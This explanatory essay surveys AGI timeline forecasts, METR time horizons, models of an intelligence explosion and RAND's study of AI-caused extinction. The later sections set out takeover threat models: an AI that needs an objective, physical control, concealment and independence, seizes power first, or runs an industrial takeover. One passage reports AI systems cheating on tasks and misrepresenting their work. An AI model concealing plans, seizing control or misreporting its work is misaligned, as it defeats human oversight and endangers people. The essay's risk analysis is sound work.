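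Researchers polled by the news site Cybernews expected AGI much sooner than those in either of the big surveys. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the site polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The poll's definition of AGI was a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Two people could agree on everything a chatbot can do and still disagree about whether it meets this loose definition. The sample is also small. Although 66% thought AGI exists already or will within five years, 52.4% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore hold both views, perhaps because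 some of them expect the breakthrough soon.

| Group | Date | What has to happen | Median or nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 352 researchers | 2016 | HLMI: machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 738 researchers | 2022 | HLMI | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2,778 researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
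| The same survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on 90% of tasks, at up to five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | As for LEAP experts | 2047, if before 2100 |
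| Cybernews, 103 researchers | October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | Three to five years |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system passes a hard Turing test, exam and coding tests, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | AI does all the coding of the best engineers, faster and more cheaply | March 2027, in a scenario |
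| Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 2025 | Human-level AI, loosely defined | 2026 to 2029 |

Forecasts with more demanding definitions give later dates, but definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Many of the LEAP experts would probably reject the company heads' dates under any reasonable definition. The experts also disagree a good deal among themselves. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the most bullish quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to make up half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least bullish quarter expected 10%.

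### How large a change by 2040

The date when AI matches people is little guide to what happens to them afterwards. LEAP includes a more relevant question, about AI's importance in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the American statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, a technology of the decade, electricity at level 8, a technology of the century, and agriculture at level 9, a technology of the millennium. Level 10, a technology of the epoch, is for changes on the scale of the rise of humans.

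In the spring of 2026 the experts gave AI on average a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9, 11% for level 10 and 30% for level 7 or below. The superforecasters' figures for levels 8, 9 and 10 were nearly the same, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%. This is the surveys' closest thing to a direct forecast of radical transformation. Level 8, the most likely single outcome, is the comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor chose for their "normal technology". But the experts also gave about one chance in three that within fourteen years AI would be at least as important as farming, which took thousands of years to spread.

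Level 10 could include futures in which humanity survives, whether AI cures most diseases and does nearly all the work under human control for eight billion healthy people, or machines govern people permanently. AI that had killed everyone by 2040 would surely belong there too, since it would be at least as important as the rise of humans. Unless the experts set that possibility aside when they answered, the average probability they gave it should be no higher than 11%, and it could be far lower. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about mass death in a separate wave, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

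Other answers from the eighth wave suggest that few panelists had the end of the species in mind. Most experts (57.5%) and superforecasters (69.8%) expected AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. Only 42% of the public agreed, although the public expected AI to matter less.

The experts seem to think AI could become as important as agriculture without becoming AGI. They gave a 35% chance of level 9 or 10 by 2040, but their AGI figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, but it fits the idea that AI could transform science or industry while remaining worse than a good professional in some occupations.

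Expectations are also rising. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered this question in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Over those nine months, the superforecasters' most common choice changed from a technology of the decade to a technology of the century.

### The trend behind the short forecasts

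People who expect human-level AI by about 2030 usually point to a measurement by METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, nearly all of them in software, and then has each model attempt the same tasks. Models do well on tasks that take people minutes and worse on tasks that take people hours. METR fits a curve to each model's results, and the task length at which the model's chance of success falls to 50% is its *time horizon*. A horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

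METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead use four to four and a half months in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

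If the horizon doubles every four months from 16 hours in March 2026, it would pass a working month (about 167 hours) in spring 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in summer 2028. At the slower pace since 2019, it would pass a year at the end of 2029. The forecasts for around 2030 therefore require the trend to continue for three more years at only about its old pace, even if the recent speed-up ends, and success on METR's tasks to carry over to other work.

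METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because so few of the tasks are that long. A change to its statistical method in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would delay the dates above by little more than a month, because errors in the starting point affect the dates much less than errors in the doubling time do.

A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. METR publishes a stricter horizon at 80% success, which was 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the kind of curve METR uses gives a success rate of 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at 16 hours, the 80% figure implies a *b* of about 0.85, and the curve then reaches 99% success only for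 tasks of about four minutes. That last figure can't be taken literally, because the curve is least reliable at its ends and faults in a few tasks can keep any model from a perfect score, but it fits Karpathy's point about the nines of reliability.

METR's choice of tasks is a more basic limit. The tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can usually score the result. An employee's work depends on knowing the firm, its customers and its recent mistakes, and often nobody can say exactly what a good result would be. Much of the recent training of models also uses problems a program can check, so they may be improving fastest on the kind of work METR measures.

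The LEAP experts knew about the trend and mostly didn't expect it to hold. When the eighth wave opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert gave even odds that it would reach 8 hours by 2030, which means doubling about every year and a half. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. For the end of 2026, all three groups' medians were between 3 and 4 hours. METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, and the model's horizon was already in that range. The experts had clearly underestimated progress over the next few months, though one result can't prove them wrong about 2050.

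### Telling a 2030 world from a 2050 one

An observation is useful if it is much more likely when human-level AI is about four years away than when it is a generation away. Many events that make news don't meet this standard. Companies will announce that they have built AGI in either case, because the term is vague and valuable to them. The case of electric motors suggests that slow profit growth would also be consistent with both timelines.

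The 80% horizon should provide an early test of these forecasts. If it keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 8 hours around the end of 2026. Even at the slower pace since 2019, it will do so in early 2027. The median expert's date is 2030. If models still fall well short of 8 hours at the end of 2028, the trend will have broken and dates around 2050 will look much more plausible. To measure longer horizons, METR or somebody else will first have to build tasks that take people weeks or months, and pay people to do them. Without such tasks, nobody could tell whether the trend had continued or had stopped in 2027.

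Evidence from outside software matters more for the LEAP definition, because AI must beat strong professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last one in which it does. If AI is going to meet the definition in 2030, then by 2028 it should be able to keep a company's accounts, prepare a court case or run a school's admissions from start to finish, with people checking only samples. If it won't meet the definition until 2050, it might prove theorems and write almost all software while people still do the central part of those jobs. Firms that use AI agents will also find out whether an agent is better at the job after six months, as a new employee would be.

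Progress in robotics would be better evidence about when HLMI will arrive than about when AGI will, because AI Impacts' definition of HLMI includes every physical task. If software outperformed every lawyer in 2030 but no machine could rewire an old house, that would meet LEAP's definition of AGI but not AI Impacts' definition of HLMI. Even a very steep METR trend is therefore little help in predicting when HLMI will arrive.

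Failure is weaker evidence than success here, because AI abilities sometimes arrive suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, at which models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. An ability missing in 2027 could therefore appear in 2028. If horizons stopped growing for several years while companies kept spending more on training, that would be much better evidence that human-level AI is a generation away.

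## Whether AI research by AI would run away

AI that merely matched people would not bring about most of the endings described so far. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a superintelligence, and Kurzweil expects merged minds millions of times more capable than ours. The dates therefore depend on how long it takes to get from human-level AI to something far above it. If HLMI arrives in 2042, as in the AI researchers' latest combined forecast, a child born in 2026 will be 18 if superintelligence follows two years later and 76 if it takes sixty years. People who expect the end within decades usually assume a gap of only months or years, because they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research itself and gets better at it as it goes.

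### Good's argument and his condition

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

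In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) quotes the argument without that condition, but he gives good reasons to think an explosion would make the condition harder to meet. AI's abilities would grow faster than people could do safety research or decide how to respond. A single system with bad goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Each new system would be so much more capable than the last that society might never get to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones.

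In September 2026, 22 researchers published a paper on the same danger, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The researchers use disease as an example. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and inject each vaccine. They add that AI could speed up safety research, and that in computer security attackers and defenders might both move at the speed of AI.

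Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that is twice as good at research will make no faster progress if the next improvement is twice as hard to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham of METR, Althoff and seven other researchers, makes this objection and shows that AI could do all AI research without an explosion if ideas get harder to find quickly enough.

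### A model with one parameter

In a simple model, the outcome depends on the return to research, *r*. Let *S* be the capability of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do with it. Let *I* be the total research effort put into the software so far, and suppose that *S* = *I*^*r*. Doubling the total effort then makes the software four times as capable if *r* is 2, but only about 1.4 times as capable if *r* is 0.5.

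Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that effort arrives at a rate proportional to *S*. To double *S*, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), which means that each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But the workforce doing it is twice as large. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^((1−*r*)/*r*), times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the rest follow like this:

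| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | First three doublings, in months | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 12, 24, 48 | No limit |
| 1 | The same | 12, 12, 12 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | 110 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 12, 8.5, 6 | 41 months |

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With *r* at 2, the doublings shorten so fast that an infinite number of them would fit into about 41 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. The formula could describe a process well for several years and then fail when something else starts to hold progress back.

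The model also keeps the number of chips fixed. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* does the same in its simulations and attributes half of recent AI progress to better software and half to more computing power. On that assumption, if companies stopped adding chips, software would have to improve twice as fast as it does now to keep overall progress at its present pace.

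### Estimates of the return to research

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three subfields of AI, measuring research effort by the number of people who published papers in each. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1 for explosive growth. But the 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the third lies entirely above 1. At 0.38, each doubling would take about three times as long as the one before.

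The central estimates of *r* could also be wrong in either direction. Computing power grew rapidly in the years they cover, so they may credit software with gains that only larger computers made possible, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main stage of training, which could make them too low.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. In their calculation, the doubling time for software starts at its current 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. This speed-up is faster than the simple model implies, because they use a separate exponent for how much more a larger workforce discovers at any one time. Its average value is 1.40, so twice as many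 researchers would make about 2.6 times as many discoveries. That is hard to believe, because researchers in larger groups tend to duplicate one another's work, and Ord gives 1 as the usual maximum. With that exponent at 1 and *r* unchanged, each doubling would take about 82% as long as the one before, and the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years.

The early part of such an explosion would not look very dramatic. Nine doublings in 17 months would make software about 500 times as efficient, but the same progress would take about 40 months at the present pace, so AI developers would be only two years ahead of schedule. In the formula, all the remaining doublings, however many there are, then happen in less than two months. The explosion is frightening because of those last weeks, but the formula is least reliable there.

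Even an *r* of exactly 1 would not be very reassuring. Software that doubled in efficiency every 4.5 months for ten years would become about a hundred million times as efficient, if physical limits allowed it. AI could therefore go far beyond human ability this century without an explosion, although people would have more time to notice and react.

### What could slow the loop down

The case for an explosion starts from the size of the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. Models used about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million digital researchers, though the true figure could be about ten times higher or lower. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate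 assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

Those 20 million researchers would have to test their ideas with little more computing power than the few thousand people before them had. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a huge model, but researchers can already predict some results from very small ones.

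Several other things could hold progress back:

- *Data.* The internet will probably not supply enough new text to sustain even the present pace after 2028. Training on problems that a program can check gets round this in mathematics and programming, but in biology models may have to wait for laboratory results.
- *Hard tasks.* Suppose that training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that stage free, training costs only half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.
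- *Narrow skills.* AI might become very good at finding faster algorithms and remain mediocre at most other work. The loop could then run away inside the laboratories with much less effect outside them.
- *Scale.* Some better algorithms help only in very large models. Once software has outrun the available chips, further improvements of this kind do nothing until someone builds more.

The models also assume that enough weak researchers can match a few strong ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. This is a good objection to any forecast that depends mainly on running more copies of the same AI more cheaply. But Chan and colleagues point out that it can also support the case for an explosion.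 If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, an AI that became as good as a genius would add far more to research than the number of copies suggests.

Ord's main objection is that equations like the ones above let each improvement take effect at once, whereas in reality somebody has to train the new system before it can start work on the next. He calls the time it takes to go round this loop the *generation time*, and proves that capability can head towards infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. It does so in an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, where AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then work twice as fast and double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that all the doublings happen within four years. Training runs for the largest models can now take three months or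 more. If no generation could take less than three months, there would be at most four a year, however large the improvement in each.

But this doesn't rule out an explosion in the ordinary sense. Ord shows that with a fixed generation time, progress can still be faster than exponential, and four generations might be enough to go from human level to far beyond it. Developers may also be able to shorten the delay by repeatedly improving the same model without retraining it from scratch, or by making training more efficient.

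Progress must eventually flatten out because computation has physical limits. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, expect that obstacles would bend even explosive growth into an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows where it would flatten. For the future of the species, the level at which progress flattens matters more than how fast it gets there. AI that levelled off slightly above the best human scientists would be much less dangerous than AI that levelled off a million times higher.

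### Loops through chips and the economy

Software is the fastest route to an explosion because a company can use a better model almost immediately. AI could also design better chips, or help build and run the factories that make them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each of these loops could sustain accelerating progress on its own at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are the authors' judgements, and the two more likely routes are also slower because they require new factories.

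Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the loops together. In their model, research in one industry makes research in others more productive, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The model then reaches a singularity within six years. Tasks that are hard for AI do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

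The 5% figure makes the result more worrying than one that depends on robots in every factory, but the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated. It also omits local politics, which can delay power stations and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues note that residents' opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

These studies have overlapping authors, so their agreement that an explosion is possible is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek wrote the growth model with Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, and also co-wrote the 22-author paper. Halperin co-wrote the Cunningham study too, as did Whitfill, who helped produce the estimates of *r*.

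### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would now keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and chips. For that to happen, each time developers double the efficiency of their algorithms, the resulting better model must make their research at least twice as productive. Otherwise the next doubling will take longer. This assumes that the return to research is about 1, which the researchers infer because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year.

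The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests, measures how much better one model is than another. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Each one-point gain must therefore raise research productivity by about 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

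Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual productivity gain at 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Early estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not clearly above zero, but Anthropic's staff said more recently that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, whereas reaching the threshold of 15% a point would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, so the true figure is probably even further below the threshold.

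Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself is plausible, but it depends on some uncertain numbers. They cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that were right and research inputs had still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. The gain per point could also have risen above the average recently. If half of the fourfold gain came in the last four points, each of those points was worth more than 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

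### What the companies report

Most of the evidence about AI research by AI comes from companies that sell AI. Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues collect the following figures, all of which are self-reported:

| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
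| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than human researchers | 50% for models from 2025, 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Productivity gain from AI | About fourfold | Anthropic's staff |
| Productivity gain from AI | 1.4 to 2 times | Technical workers in a METR survey |
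| Share of OpenAI's research computing that went to internal coding by AI | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |

The rise from 1% to 26% is the most striking of these, but, as Narayanan argued, handing work to AI is not the same as making faster progress. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this index, and it reports no sustained doubling of its pace of progress so far. The hundredfold rise at OpenAI shows that the company thinks its agents are worth much more computing power, but the share could still be small if it started near zero.

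OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Ramez Naam, who doubts that an explosion is under way, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Even if he is right, AI could be speeding up research in ways that the test does not cover. But if research by AI were already running away, one would expect to see it in the results on real tasks.

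Chan and colleagues also report that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging problems at OpenAI that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Chan and colleagues still expect AI to take over much more of the research within a few years, partly because the trend in time horizons suggests that AI will be able to complete projects of several months by mid-2028. They think productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They base this on Cunningham and colleagues, so it is not a second measurement.

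### What researchers expect

AI researchers are divided about the explosion argument. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it is to be broadly correct that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The typical answer was 41–60%, the same as in 2016 and 2022. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved much earlier, but opinions about what would happen afterwards hardly changed.

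The 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 were more worried. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first helps with programming, then takes over parts of research and finally does the whole job. They disagreed about how fast this would happen and whether it would run away. The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and found some of those who accepted by searching for papers on intelligence explosions and others through personal contacts. They also defined an explosion for the interviewees as exponential growth, which in the model above requires no acceleration.

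Forecasters were sceptical when METR asked them a more precise question in August 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power combined with the efficiency of algorithms) would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. These forecasts are compatible, since a system might build its successor alone but not much faster than people would.

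### The measurement that would settle it

The most useful measurement would be how much research productivity rises with each increase in a model's capability, with the same staff and chips. A company could give its newest model to randomly chosen research teams and the previous model to the others. After a few months, it could compare how much each group had reduced the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level. If the gain stayed above the threshold for several generations of models, an explosion would be very likely unless something else ran short. If each increase in capability brought a smaller gain than the last, the feedback loop would be weakening, no matter how much of the code AI wrote.

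No company has published such a result. Cunningham and colleagues recommend a randomised trial of this kind. It is also unclear how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. The ideal test would give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, but that is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both. They also want companies to disclose how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Nobody outside the companies has good figures for this, so it is hard to say even how fast research inputs are growing.

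Companies have commercial reasons to keep these numbers private, and they may keep the systems private too. Seventeen of the 25 researchers in the interviews expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI that is best at research for themselves. Chan and colleagues want governments to require regular reports and to consider placing independent auditors inside the companies. They estimate that progress could become ten times faster within a year and a half of full automation, so yearly reports might show the acceleration only once before then.

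## Whether AI could kill everyone, and how likely forecasters think it

An AI far more capable than people would still need a physical way to kill about 8.3 billion of them, including those in places as remote as the villages of Greenland. Killing most people would not end the species if a few thousand survivors could find one another and raise children. RAND, an American research organisation, is one of the few groups to have studied extinction separately from lesser disasters.

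### How RAND tested the idea

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its lead author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They then tried to disprove that hypothesis. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone, but not whether it would try to, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

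This approach has an advantage over asking people for probabilities because others can check its claims, such as how much farmland fallout would cover. But researchers can only use it to test ways of killing everyone that somebody has thought of. Vermeer's team chose nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate.

Nuclear war looked the least able to end the species. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer expects some people to survive. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, in an article summarised in The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, thinks today's arsenals could kill roughly half of humanity, mostly through nuclear winter and famine. RAND's analysis gives good reason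 to doubt the common belief, repeated in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that nuclear weapons could kill everyone.

An AI would also have to get hold of the weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that RAND concluded AI could not cause the weapons to be used "at present" because of strict safeguards, but that this could change if governments gave AI a role in launch decisions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, points out that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, had to enter on a USB drive. Walsh cites the same worm to show that isolation can fail. Both are right, because isolation made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

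RAND was less reassuring about disease. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes RAND's report as saying that the team could not determine whether disease presents a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility". Killing everyone with a disease would be very hard, because even one that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, or about 100 in a city of a million. To bring the population below 5,000, which some surveys count as extinction, it would have to kill all but one person in about 1.7 million.

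Some people would probably be immune, and others would isolate themselves. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, American Samoa closed its ports and had no deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its population. Vermeer regards such isolated communities as the main obstacle. Walsh adds that diseases which spread easily tend to be less lethal, because a victim who dies quickly has less time to infect others. This is only a tendency among natural diseases, so it offers weaker protection against a deliberately designed one.

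RAND found "a true extinction threat" in only one case, heating the climate. Ordinary climate change would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries or longer, and enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Somebody would have to manufacture them on a huge scale and hide this from every government until it was too late. RAND found it unclear how AI would help with that. Because of this case, the team did not confirm its hypothesis, a fact often left out of summaries that present the study as reassuring.

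### Four things an AI would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could not cause extinction by any of these means unless it met four conditions:

- *An objective.* It would have to aim at extinction, because none of the three scenarios could happen by accident.
- *Physical control.* It would need command of weapons, factories or other equipment.
- *Help and secrecy.* It would have to persuade people to assist it and conceal what it was doing for long enough.
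- *Independence.* It would have to keep working after its human maintainers were dead, since reaching the last survivors would take much longer than causing the first wave of deaths.

The four conditions are correlated, because an AI that could run power stations by itself would probably also be good at persuasion and concealment. The chance of all four together could therefore be close to the chance of the least likely one. If each had an even chance, multiplying them as though they were independent would give about 6%, which could be far too low.

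The hardest requirement for now is probably that the AI could keep running without people. Today's AI runs in data centres that need electricity, spare parts and technicians. If most of the technicians died, the power would fail and the AI would stop before it could kill the survivors. An AI with its own plans would therefore have a strong reason not to attack until machines could maintain other machines. On this view, the risk of extinction depends at least as much on progress in robotics as on progress in reasoning.

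RAND also considered several disasters together. A small population that had survived one would be much more vulnerable to the next, including a natural one. Showing that each means alone would leave survivors therefore doesn't rule out extinction from a combination of them. Even so, the report concludes that an actor would have to seek extinction deliberately and overcome significant constraints to cause it.

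### The demand for a mechanism

When Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought extinction into the news in September 2026, several scientists complained that nobody had explained how it would happen. Khlaaf told Scripps News that "scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments", meaning that it must be possible to prove or disprove a scientific claim.

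Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, objected to the biology. He compared making a pathogen to building with Lego without instructions, where the structure collapses if one piece goes in at the wrong time. If a good design were enough, he said, developing drugs would be easy. He also noted that chemical attacks remain rare, even though information about the weapons has been public for years, because laws and police control the materials.

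Xing's points are a strong argument against the idea that a clever program could go straight from a design to a pandemic, but a weaker one if the AI had many human helpers, some of whom would not know what they were helping with. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that scientists already ask AI which experiments to run, so a much smarter system might trick one of them. That would remove one obstacle, but Larsen did not explain how the AI would reach isolated communities, which RAND considered a bigger obstacle.

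Nate Soares thinks the details don't matter, because a superintelligence would find methods that no human can imagine. His argument has some merit, since a chess beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict a single move. But the beginner is confident because grandmasters have won thousands of games under the same rules, and there is no such record of superintelligences defeating humanity. Xing called the appeal to an unfathomable mind "handwaving" and said that laws need a chain of physical evidence.

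Khlaaf's standard also needs to be applied with care, because nobody could confirm a prediction of human extinction, and a forecast of 10% is compatible with either outcome. But people can test the steps along the way, such as whether an AI can run a factory alone or hide a plan from its developers. Soares's argument becomes unscientific only if no failure by AIs at these steps would make him less confident.

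### Control first, extinction later

The best reply to RAND is that an AI would seek power before trying to kill everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on these risks, makes this argument in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants. An AI that took power in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. It might not need much force if it could manipulate the media or pay people to do its work.

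This reply removes several of RAND's obstacles. Secrecy no longer matters once nobody can resist, and a ruler with permanent control can look for isolated communities for as long as it takes. The German occupation of the Netherlands supports the point. Over five years, the Germans murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, with the help of local records and officials. Germany's defeat helped save those who survived in hiding, but an AI with permanent control could keep searching.

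However, the Germans killed these people because they wanted them dead. They did not try to kill everyone in the Netherlands, whose workers and farms they could use. The Observatory says that extinction would follow "if desired", so its reply shows how an AI could end the species but not why it would. A commenter also complains that the post changes the subject from extinction to loss of control and never describes a concrete method.

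Soares argues that AI could kill everyone without aiming to. He imagines robots that can build power stations, factories and more robots, which he calls a new mechanical form of life. If such a system were trying to run more computers and did not care about people, he told Scripps News, "they just transform the world into a configuration that we cannot survive". RAND's first condition, that the AI must aim at extinction, does not apply to this scenario. People have unintentionally wiped out many species by turning their habitats into farms.

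A lasting industrial takeover is therefore a more serious route to extinction than one sudden attack. It would not depend on a perfect weapon, and shelters would not help for long if the environment outside never recovered. But it requires an enormous industry that works without people, and nothing close to that exists. Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for putting Tesla's Optimus robot on the market. Walsh argues that a machine trying to rebuild the planet would run into planning permission, lawsuits and public anger long before it finished. Those obstacles would slow an AI still subject to human law, but not one that had already taken control.

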